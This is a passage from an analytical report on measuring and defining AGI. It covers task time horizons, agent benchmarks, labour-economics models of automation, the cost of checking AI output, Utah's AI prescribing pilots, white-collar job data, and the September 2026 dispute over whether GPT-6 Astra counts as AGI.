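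The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this trend than in any single model's figure. For example, METR estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

The estimated horizons also depend on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the example, the largest changes would give a 50% horizon of 78 minutes and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes.

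METR is also running out of hard tasks. It enlarged its collection in January 2026, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several mistakes people make with these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster. So the 11 days Claude spent porting Bun aren't an 11-day horizon. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one.

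A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do any intellectual work that takes two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. On the Remote Labor Index, agents have no meaningful time horizon, because their success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

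Even within software, the person in the comparison is more like a new hire than an experienced employee. On tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks were in the first group could give those to the agent with some confidence.

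Most paid work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and a program to check the answer. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

### Operating the software

Two newer tests focus on whether agents can use the programs that people use at work. One of them, Agents' Last Exam, uses workflows from the careers of practitioners in 55 areas of non-physical work, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. An agent may have to design a part in engineering software, analyse brain scans or add visual effects to a film. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 came first, passing 24.0% of the tasks with a mean score of 42.8%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives the model a pass rate of 23.8%.

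In September OpenAI published a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. This looks more like a mean score, which gives credit for partly finished work, than a pass rate. OpenAI's table also lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%, and in June that model had a mean score of 40.5% but passed only about 22% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra therefore probably completes far fewer than 59% of the tasks.

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. The best model in September, GPT-6 Astra, scored 41.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 31.4%, according to OpenAI's table. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1% according to OpenAI and 28.8% according to a Zapier post that eChai Ventures reproduced. GPT-6 Astra's lead over it is therefore about 23 or 13 points, depending on the source.

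### Which stages could these tests certify?

GDPval fits a percentile-based scheme best. A system whose work was always better than that of exactly half the people in an occupation would win half of its comparisons with randomly chosen members. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the experts who applied, so those it chose were well above average, and a score of 74% is strong evidence for DeepMind's Competent level on document work with clear instructions. Competent AGI requires that level on most cognitive tasks, and the score isn't evidence of that. A system could also get the same win rate by being good at every task or by being excellent at three out of four and useless at the fourth.

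The Remote Labor Index could help show whether an AI system has reached OpenAI's Level 3, which Bloomberg describes as an agent that works for several days on a user's behalf. The index's average project takes a person three and a half working days, and the agent gets no help. A score of 90% would be convincing for freelance projects of this kind, but 15.8% is far below that. Even a 90% score wouldn't be enough to show that a system is Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker, because the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

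Time horizons could in principle be used to show that an agent has reached Level 3 in software. But three eight-hour days are 24 hours, and METR's measurements are reliable only up to 16. Most people also wouldn't leave an agent that fails half the time alone with their work. To claim Level 3 on this evidence, a developer would need longer tasks and a horizon at 80% reliability or more.

Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench can show whether an agent has the computer skills a remote worker needs. A test on an employer's own tasks, like Epoch AI's, comes closer to certifying that an AI can fill a role such as "research intern", as long as the employer fixes the tasks and the pass mark before seeing the models' work. OpenAI's data on its own researchers also come from an employer's own tasks, but an AI classifier judged the results.

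None of these tests could show that an AI is an innovator. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a professional has already done every piece of work, so an AI can match or improve on an existing answer but has no open question to solve. The tests also could not show that an AI can do the work of an organisation, because the work ends when the agent hands over the file and the agent never has to deal with later complaints from customers.

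## Why is doing the tasks not the same as filling the job?

An employee who has finished a file still has to fit it with her colleagues' work, change it when the client changes his mind and answer for any mistakes. Economists studied the difference between doing tasks and filling a job long before language models existed, because earlier machines also took over parts of jobs.

### The task model of labour

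In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane explained how computers affect work by looking at the tasks within each job. They sorted tasks as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, as *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts. A task is routine if a programmer can write rules for doing it. Adding up invoices is a routine cognitive task, and writing a persuasive letter is a non-routine one. The economists argued that computers replace people at routine tasks and make them more productive at the rest.

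Language models have blurred that boundary. Nobody can write down the rules for a persuasive letter, but a model can learn to write one from examples. The three economists' method of examining the tasks within jobs is still useful, even though their list of what machines can't do is out of date.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later modelled the whole economy as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. But the economy also gains new tasks that people do better than machines, which raises demand for labour again, as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) explains.

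Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. People do 70 of them, so they earn 70% of the total. If machines take over 20 of those tasks, people's share falls to 50%. If 25 new tasks then appear and people do them all, they do 75 of 125 tasks and their share rises to 60%. Counting only the 20 automated tasks would exaggerate how much work people had lost.

Figures about "exposure" to AI need similar care. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* cites a finding that 80% of American workers have jobs in which language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks. For a worker at the bottom of that range, the other 90% of tasks would be unaffected.

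### One weak step

The task model adds up the tasks, but in many jobs one task done badly ruins the rest of the work. In 1993 Michael Kremer built a theory of production around this, in which the value of a product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together. He named it after the O-ring, the type of rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and destroyed it, although thousands of other parts were working.

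Suppose a paralegal prepares a court filing in ten steps, from finding the right form to delivering the filing before the deadline. If an AI system does all ten and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole filing right is the product of its chances of getting each step right.

| Reliability at each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
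| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

If the system gets each step right 95% of the time, it would look excellent in a test of separate tasks but would spoil four filings in ten. A person who caught and fixed four out of five errors at each step would raise the reliability of each step from 95% to 99%, and the share of filings completed correctly from 60% to 90%. Much of an employee's value may come from noticing errors like these.

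The theory also implies that good work at one step is worth more when the other steps are good. If a person improves one step from 95% to 99%, the filing's chance of success rises by 2.5 percentage points when the other nine steps are at 95%, and by 3.7 points when they are at 99%. Better AI can therefore make the remaining human work more valuable, at least until AI can do that work too.

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) applies Kremer's idea to estimates of which occupations AI could replace. It considers a task with five steps, four of which AI can do perfectly and one of which it can't do safely at all. The paper gives the task the score of its weakest step, zero, because a person still has to be involved. Averaging the steps would give 0.8, which would suggest that the task is mostly automated.

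That score is a sensible measure of replacement but a poor measure of time saved. If the last step is a one-minute signature, the person may be able to handle 50 cases a day instead of five. Workers can also move their time to the tasks that remain, a possibility that Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point to and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) mentions. A paralegal who no longer fills in forms could spend longer with witnesses, which might improve the filings rather than increase their number.

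### How much faster can a partly automated job go?

If AI takes over 80% of the hours in a job and the other 20% stay the same, the job can be done at most five times as fast. Even if the AI works instantly, 40 hours of work still takes eight hours. In general, if AI takes over a share *p* of the hours, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 / (1 − *p*).

The last column below accounts for the time spent checking the AI's work. It assumes that checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work by hand, close to the 27% in OpenAI's calculation for GPT-5 on GDPval.

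| Share of hours automated | Hours left in a 40-hour week | Greatest speed-up | Greatest speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 8 | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 4 | 10 times | 3.1 times |
| 95% | 2 | 20 times | 3.5 times |
| 100% | 0 | No limit | 4 times |

Without checking, automating the last few hours matters enormously. With checking, it matters much less.

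*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* finds that the gains also depend on how the automated tasks are arranged in a workflow, as well as on how many there are. Suppose AI can do five of the ten steps in a filing. If they are the first five, the paralegal can check the result once, before she starts the sixth. If they are every other step, she has to check five times. If each check takes ten minutes, she spends 50 minutes checking instead of ten.

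None of these speed-ups translates directly into a number of jobs. If ten paralegals each become 11% faster, nine of them can do the work of all ten. One job is then lost, even though the AI can't fill a paralegal's job on its own. But if lower fees bring in 11% more clients, all ten keep their jobs.

### The cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) analyze the transition to AGI by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verification depends on human time and experience. They expect the cost of automation to fall much faster, so that AI systems produce more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

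The two costs divide work into four zones. The names below come from their paper, but the examples are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: a short program that a user can run at once | Runaway risk zone: thousands of linked purchasing decisions over a year |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: a haircut | Pure tacit zone: choosing which trainee will make a good manager |

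This helps explain why chatbots and image generators became popular first. Users can check a picture or a short answer in seconds. For longer and riskier work, Catalini and colleagues conclude that the value people get from AI is "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth", however much the AI produces. For example, a law firm whose five lawyers can each check six contracts a day can safely send out 30. If its AI drafts 3,000 a day instead of 30, the firm can still send out only 30 unless it sends some that its lawyers haven't properly checked.

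They also expect fewer people to be able to check the work. Lawyers learn to spot a bad contract partly by drafting dull ones as juniors. If AI does all the junior work, a firm saves money now, but in fifteen years it will have fewer people who can check contracts.

But "strictly" is too strong, because people don't have to check every item. If the firm checks 300 contracts picked at random and finds no serious error, it can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1%, because a higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one. The calculation is the same whether the 300 came from a batch of 30,000 or 3 million. So as long as the contracts are similar, a larger batch takes less checking work per contract.

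Software can also do some of the checking. The proof checker Lean accepted Axiom's 43 million lines of mathematics without anyone having to read them all. Catalini and colleagues reject using AI to check AI because both systems may have the same blind spots. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. The risk of shared blind spots is a good reason to distrust a model that reviews its own work, but a weaker reason to distrust a proof checker, which applies fixed rules, or a second model that tests have shown to catch different mistakes.

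Even if sampling shows an error rate below 1%, that rate may be fine for contracts but disastrous for aircraft repairs, and the results may no longer hold once a company replaces the model. Checking is therefore likely to hold back automation most where errors are rare but very damaging, and where each case differs from the last. Catalini and colleagues offer a theory but don't measure how much of the economy consists of such work.

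### A moving target

A job also changes as AI takes over parts of it. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) explains Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that the effect on a job depends on which tasks a machine removes. When it removes the tasks that need little expertise, the job requires more expertise, so wages rise but fewer people are employed. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and wages fall. Satellite navigation had a similar effect on taxi driving by making it less important to know every street in a city.

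Employers are already rewriting job descriptions. The consultancy PwC concluded that entry-level work hadn't disappeared but had changed into work that young people struggle to get (Lichtenberg, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, 2026). McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 70% of American workers may spend more than 15% of their time on new tasks. A system that could do everything a junior analyst did in 2025 might not meet the requirements for a junior analyst today.

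This creates a problem for OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by "most economically valuable work" without saying which year's work counts. Suppose an economy spends $100 billion on five kinds of work in 2025. AI then learns to do three of them (drafting, bookkeeping and software), and their prices fall by 90%. Customers buy three times as much drafting, the same amount of bookkeeping and six times as much software. They spend the savings on other things, including a new kind of work.

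| Kind of work | Can AI do it? | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Spending later ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | Yes | 30 | 9 |
| Bookkeeping | Yes | 20 | 2 |
| Writing software | Yes | 15 | 9 |
| Negotiating for clients | No | 20 | 30 |
| Teaching and counselling | No | 15 | 25 |
| Checking AI's work and answering for it | No | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **100** |
| **Share that AI can do** | | **65%** | **20%** |

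The AI can do 65% of the economically valuable work in the 2025 basket, which is "most" of it, but 20% of the work in the later basket. It has lost no abilities, and customers are buying far more of its work. At 2025 prices, that work would be worth $200 billion a year, twice the size of the whole original economy.

Anyone who measures AGI by economic value has to choose between these baskets. A fixed basket makes results comparable from year to year, and a system that has passed can't fail later just because its work became cheap. But the basket becomes outdated, and after 20 years it may mainly test whether AI can do jobs that nobody has any more. An updated basket shows what employers still need people for. But mastering a task lowers that task's weight in the basket, so AI could keep improving for decades without ever reaching "most".

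The fixed basket of tasks is better for defining a milestone, as long as somebody publishes it before testing begins. For deciding what to teach in schools, the updated basket is better. Government statisticians face a similar choice when they measure inflation, because shoppers keep changing what they buy, and the statisticians often publish more than one index.

### Permission to prescribe

Some jobs also require permission. A medical student who could diagnose as well as her professors still couldn't prescribe until she had a licence. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne to adults. The company says no US state regulator had allowed this before.

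In a Utah pilot, a patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and an app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes (Lund, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, 2026). The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A dermatologist's job includes both, as well as recognising skin cancer.

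Doctors' oversight loosens in three stages. The table follows the company's description, as Lund reports it.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two doctors separately approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No number given | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

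ASCO AI in Oncology gives slightly different details, with one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly ones in the third.

The three stages differ in how much evidence the state has and how much risk it accepts. They can't be levels of ability, because the software could be identical in all three. The conditions for moving to the next stage do partly measure the system, since doctors must agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and no patient may suffer a serious adverse event. The state must also approve each move in writing.

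The first stage will provide only limited evidence. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same reasoning as for the 300 contracts. The agreement rate will also be uncertain. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate is 96% and each of the 100 patients gets one prescription, the measured rate has about a one in five chance of falling below 95%. Agreement with doctors also doesn't show that patients' skin improved.

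Utah's earlier pilot supports the view that the stages mostly reflect trust. In January 2026 the state let a system from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors had to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The acne system needs fewer supervised patients, even though starting a new treatment sounds harder than renewing an old one. An unsuitable acne cream does less harm than the wrong heart medicine, so the numbers probably depend more on how much harm a mistake could do than on which system is better.

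Trust in the institutions also matters. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, partly because the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). State officials replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. Later, five months of results showed that doctors agreed with the AI in most cases (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

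Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that this approach lets companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance later. He would prefer to license AI systems roughly as states license doctors, with common standards that each system must meet before treating anyone. Such a licence would measure ability better than Utah's stages do, because every system would face the same test.

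Somebody also has to be responsible when a prescription harms a patient, and normally it is the doctor who signs it. Under Utah's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, and the state doesn't endorse the technology. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said of the Doctronic pilot that courts hadn't yet decided whether the company behind an AI has a doctor's responsibility for errors.

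A doctor makes a decision and takes responsibility for it, but under the contract, the software makes the decision and the company takes responsibility. If courts and insurers accept that arrangement, AI could replace a worker without being able to take responsibility for anything. Until they do, employers have a reason to keep a person to sign off on decisions.

### What employment data show

If AI were filling jobs in large numbers, the effect should eventually appear in employment figures. In November 2026, the labour-market researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives actual employment as about 31.9 million, 4.5% below the expected 33.4 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000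 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The report's researchers say employers never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. That is consistent with AI automating only part of each job. A manager whose team has become 10% faster may not be able to name anyone whose job AI can do, but when someone leaves, she can divide the work among the rest of the team instead of hiring a replacement.

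The size of the gap depends on which years set the trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* uses growth from 2015 to 2019 and finds a gap of about 3 million jobs, or 8%. His group of industries seems to be slightly larger, but the choice of trend also matters a lot. If 33 million people worked in these jobs at the end of 2019, growth of 1.9% a year would produce nearly 1.3 million more jobs by the end of 2026 than 1.4% a year. No one can determine from data which rate would have continued without AI.

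Other causes are also plausible, and the researchers behind the November report mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the start of the decline. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), and ChatGPT came out that month. Few firms could have reorganised around it by the following spring, and AI agents that work for days came much later.

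Levanon reasonably replies that if the pandemic boom were the whole explanation, the gap should have shrunk since then as conditions returned to normal, but it has kept growing. It appears in insurance and law as well as technology, and the information industry accounts for less than a tenth of it. Output in these industries kept rising while employment fell, so each worker now produces more. AI probably explains some of the recent gap, but nobody has shown how much.

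Firms may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) suggests that some of the decline reflects companies cutting costs in anticipation of AI. Such a cut is evidence of what the company believes about AI, and the company may have to fill the job again if the AI disappoints.

Counting jobs can miss an effect on wages. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and identified those most exposed to AI from records of how people used Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower, but Edlich and Slok detected no effect on employment. Their data end before the agents of 2026, and they work for Apollo, an investment firm.

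Young workers may be affected first. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. If that continues, it will be an early sign of the shortage of future checkers that Catalini and colleagues predict.

### How long will adoption take?

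Employment data also lag behind what AI can do because firms take time to change. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) models this lag by separating the share of tasks that AI could do from the share that firms actually give it, which moves gradually toward the first. The paper uses this distinction to support a Marxist theory of profit, but it is useful without that theory.

Suppose AI could do 80% of the tasks in an economy, but firms haven't given it any yet. If each year they give it a tenth of the remaining tasks it could do, it will do 33% of all tasks after five years. If they give it half of them each year, it will do 78%. So two people can agree about what AI can do and still disagree this much about how many tasks it will be doing in five years.

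In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to be slow because it can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change, and they argue that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity, which brought early factory owners little gain when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

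The opposing view is that firms won't have to redesign anything to use a "drop-in remote worker" like the one Aschenbrenner predicted, because they already know how to give a new employee a laptop, a password and a manager. Aschenbrenner argued that such an AI would be much easier to adopt than earlier systems, so its economic effect could come as a sudden jump. On this view, the history of electricity is a poor guide because the AI, unlike an electric motor, could read a company's manuals and help plan its own installation.

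Anthropic has outlined three levels of disruption to the American job market, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that losses on that scale could happen within four years. One in five of the country's 31.9 million white-collar jobs is about 6.4 million, or 1.6 million a year. Since April 2023 the country has lost about 200,000 white-collar jobs a year from all causes, so the pace would have to increase eightfold. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman have softened their predictions about jobs.

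Recent experience supports each side in different kinds of work. Programmers have adopted AI agents very quickly. They can test a program before anyone uses it, they can undo most mistakes, and they need only their employer's permission. In medicine, Utah has allowed one narrow system to choose among acne treatments, for a year, under a contract with the state. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems strongest for licensed occupations where mistakes can't be undone, and weakest for remote office work that is easy to check.

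A drop-in AI worker has to be reliable enough to work unsupervised. If a person has to check every filing, the AI is still a tool, and the firm needs time to build a process around it. If the AI's reliability at each of ten steps rose from 95% to 99.9%, the firm could stop checking most filings, and adoption might speed up suddenly.

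## How much does the choice of scheme change the verdict and the forecast?

Two people can agree about how reliable an AI system is and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI, as happened when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### The claims and the replies

At the launch briefing on 3 September, Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that he left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

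He was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but people turned out to have their own definitions. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is mainly a prediction about what people will accept as AGI, so it could come true even if Astra met no published definition.

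Jensen Huang's post on X followed on 6 September. Huang, who sold OpenAI the chips, was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas (The Next Web, 2026). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors were unmoved. Huang had also said in March that AGI was here, under a definition based on building a billion-dollar company (Fortune, 2026), so the two announcements can't both mark AGI's arrival by the same definition.

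Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the reply. Marcus had made a broader argument about earlier claims in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro object that people confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

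Marcus has also committed himself to a standard, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the bet, which is on whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by that date. A panel of judges will decide. If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning for the bet to be even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance, but that forecast is much too old to be a guide now. One of the tasks is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check, which agents have since done for the 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups.

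Forrester, a research and advisory company, objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair, since one task is to make a Nobel-calibre discovery, which almost no one with general intelligence ever does. But the bet refers to "AI systems", which makes it easier than it looks, since eight different programs might be enough to win it even though none of them would be general.

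The AGI Society replied more systematically, comparing Astra against a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's to Google DeepMind's levels. It found evidence that Astra has several of the abilities researchers associate with general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain by how the system was designed, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

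It also separated Astra's results from OpenAI's. A more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that software could check. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build but weak evidence that the model in Huang's post is AGI.

Astra's most impressive result on a test of general ability was its score of up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize, the test's maker, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to an article from ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. In the same article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says the test measures only part of AGI, and that probably no single test will ever be enough because AGI is general.

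Forrester classed Astra as AGI, using criteria it had published in August 2025, so it could not have fitted them to Astra. Its definition requires software that acts autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. But its first stage, "competent AGI", only requires a system to be effective in one domain under close supervision, so a system could qualify as AGI without being general or autonomous. Forrester's verdict of "barely competent" seems a reasonable description of Astra, but the first stage would be better named something other than AGI.

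### One model, four verdicts

The table below rates GPT-6 Astra on four of the schemes, using the evidence now available. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but the September dispute was about the earlier model.

| Scheme | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Deciding evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | Level 2, or Level 4 if supervised work counts at Level 3 | 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems; help in improving a result on the gaps between prime numbers | A record of dependable unsupervised work lasting several days |
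| DeepMind's grid | Probably Competent AGI | High scores in mathematics, science and computer use; an older model did at least as well as professionals in 74% of GDPval comparisons | An agreed list of tasks, with skilled adults' results on each |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not met | 41.4% on AutomationBench; in October OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help | Results on a representative sample of paid work, with workers' results for comparison |
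| Automated research intern | Met, by OpenAI's definition | OpenAI's announcement of 6 September; its researchers ask colleagues for help less often | A success rate for tasks of a few days, and an outside judge |

The least certain verdict is "probably Competent". If "most cognitive tasks" means just over half, and the tasks are desk work that a person finishes in a day, Astra very likely does as well as the median skilled adult. If the testers require nine tasks out of ten and include remembering a client for a month, its rating probably drops to Emerging.

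The verdict on the Charter also assumes that office staff can complete more than 41.4% of AutomationBench's workflows. That is Astra's score, and there is no human score to compare it with. Staff presumably can, because businesses rely on them to do this kind of work. The Charter also requires "highly autonomous" systems, and success on 46% of half-day research tasks falls well short of that.

OpenAI's research-intern announcement was about its agents in general, so other models may have done some of the work. If the milestone were Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker instead, the verdict would be no, because that worker has to finish projects of several weeks on its own.

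These differences come from the choice of scheme, not from disagreement about the facts. Someone who accepts every number in the table could truthfully say that Astra is AGI (at the Competent level of DeepMind's grid) or that it isn't (by the Charter's definition).

A manager deciding what to delegate would learn most from the five levels, because the gap at Level 3 shows that a model can help make a discovery and still need someone to check its paperwork. The grid's single rating, Competent, does not show this. But the levels do not measure breadth. A system that innovated only in mathematics would reach the same Level 4 as one that innovated in every science, whereas the grid would keep the mathematics system in the narrow column.

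The Charter is the only one of the four schemes that requires looking at the whole economy. A finance minister who wants to know how much work machines could take over can't find out from a mathematics score or one company's research department. The Charter's weakness is that its verdict would still be no if the share of valuable work that AI could do better than people rose from 5% to 45%.

The research intern milestone is the narrowest of the four, but in one respect the most informative, because OpenAI could observe what its own staff did when they had the agents available. Lower attendance at office hours, for example, is a sign of usefulness that a percentile would not include. However, a school or hospital can learn very little from this milestone.

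### One claim, six kinds of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, applies this kind of comparison to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, and asks whether the claim holds under each kind.

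| Kind of definition | What counts as an achievement | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based | Doing tasks well | AGI |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Capability ontology | A position on a scale of abilities | Not AGI |
| Psychometric | A profile of scores on mental tests | Not AGI |
| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Not AGI |
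| Deflationary | Nothing, because it rejects the yes-or-no question | No verdict |

In 2023, Google DeepMind rated the best chatbots only "Emerging" on its capability ontology. The psychometric profile by Hendrycks and colleagues showed a gap in long-term memory. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how efficiently a system learns, and the best competition entry of 2025 scored only 24% on a private set of ARC problems that people find easy.

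The claim predictably passed under the performance-based definition, because it nearly restates that definition. Outperforming "a well-educated adult" at "many cognitive tasks" is a low standard, since a calculator from the 1970s could do so at many kinds of arithmetic. If the claim had said "nearly all cognitive tasks", the performance-based verdict would probably have changed too.

The count of one yes among six also can't be read as a vote, because it depends on how Aguilera Briones grouped the definitions. Dividing performance into exams and paid work would have produced seven kinds of definition and perhaps two yeses. Aguilera Briones did the grouping, the scoring and the demonstration alone, and acknowledges in the paper that other people still need to apply the method independently. Until several people have scored the same definitions and compared their answers, the table is best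 treated as a well-organised argument.

Its evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, and the verdict on skill acquisition is the most likely to change. In the first six months of ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from about 1% to 62.7%, which Astra achieved with the standard software. Forrester observes, however, that Astra lost what it had learned in the test when the run ended, and a person who forgot every game as soon as she stopped playing would not seem a good learner.

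The economic verdict would probably still be "undecided", because nobody has shown how many of America's missing white-collar jobs AI replaced.

### Who may set, certify and revise a threshold?

Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, who checks this from outside, and who may change the definition. A definition of AGI can be sound even if its author profits from it, but the paper argues that it still deserves suspicion, as would a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

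The table applies some of these questions to thresholds that people have already used or proposed.

| Threshold | Who set it | Who certifies it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| AGI in the 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI | The two companies | An independent panel of experts | The two companies, which dropped it in 2026 |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Google DeepMind | Testers, with an independent audit | Google DeepMind |
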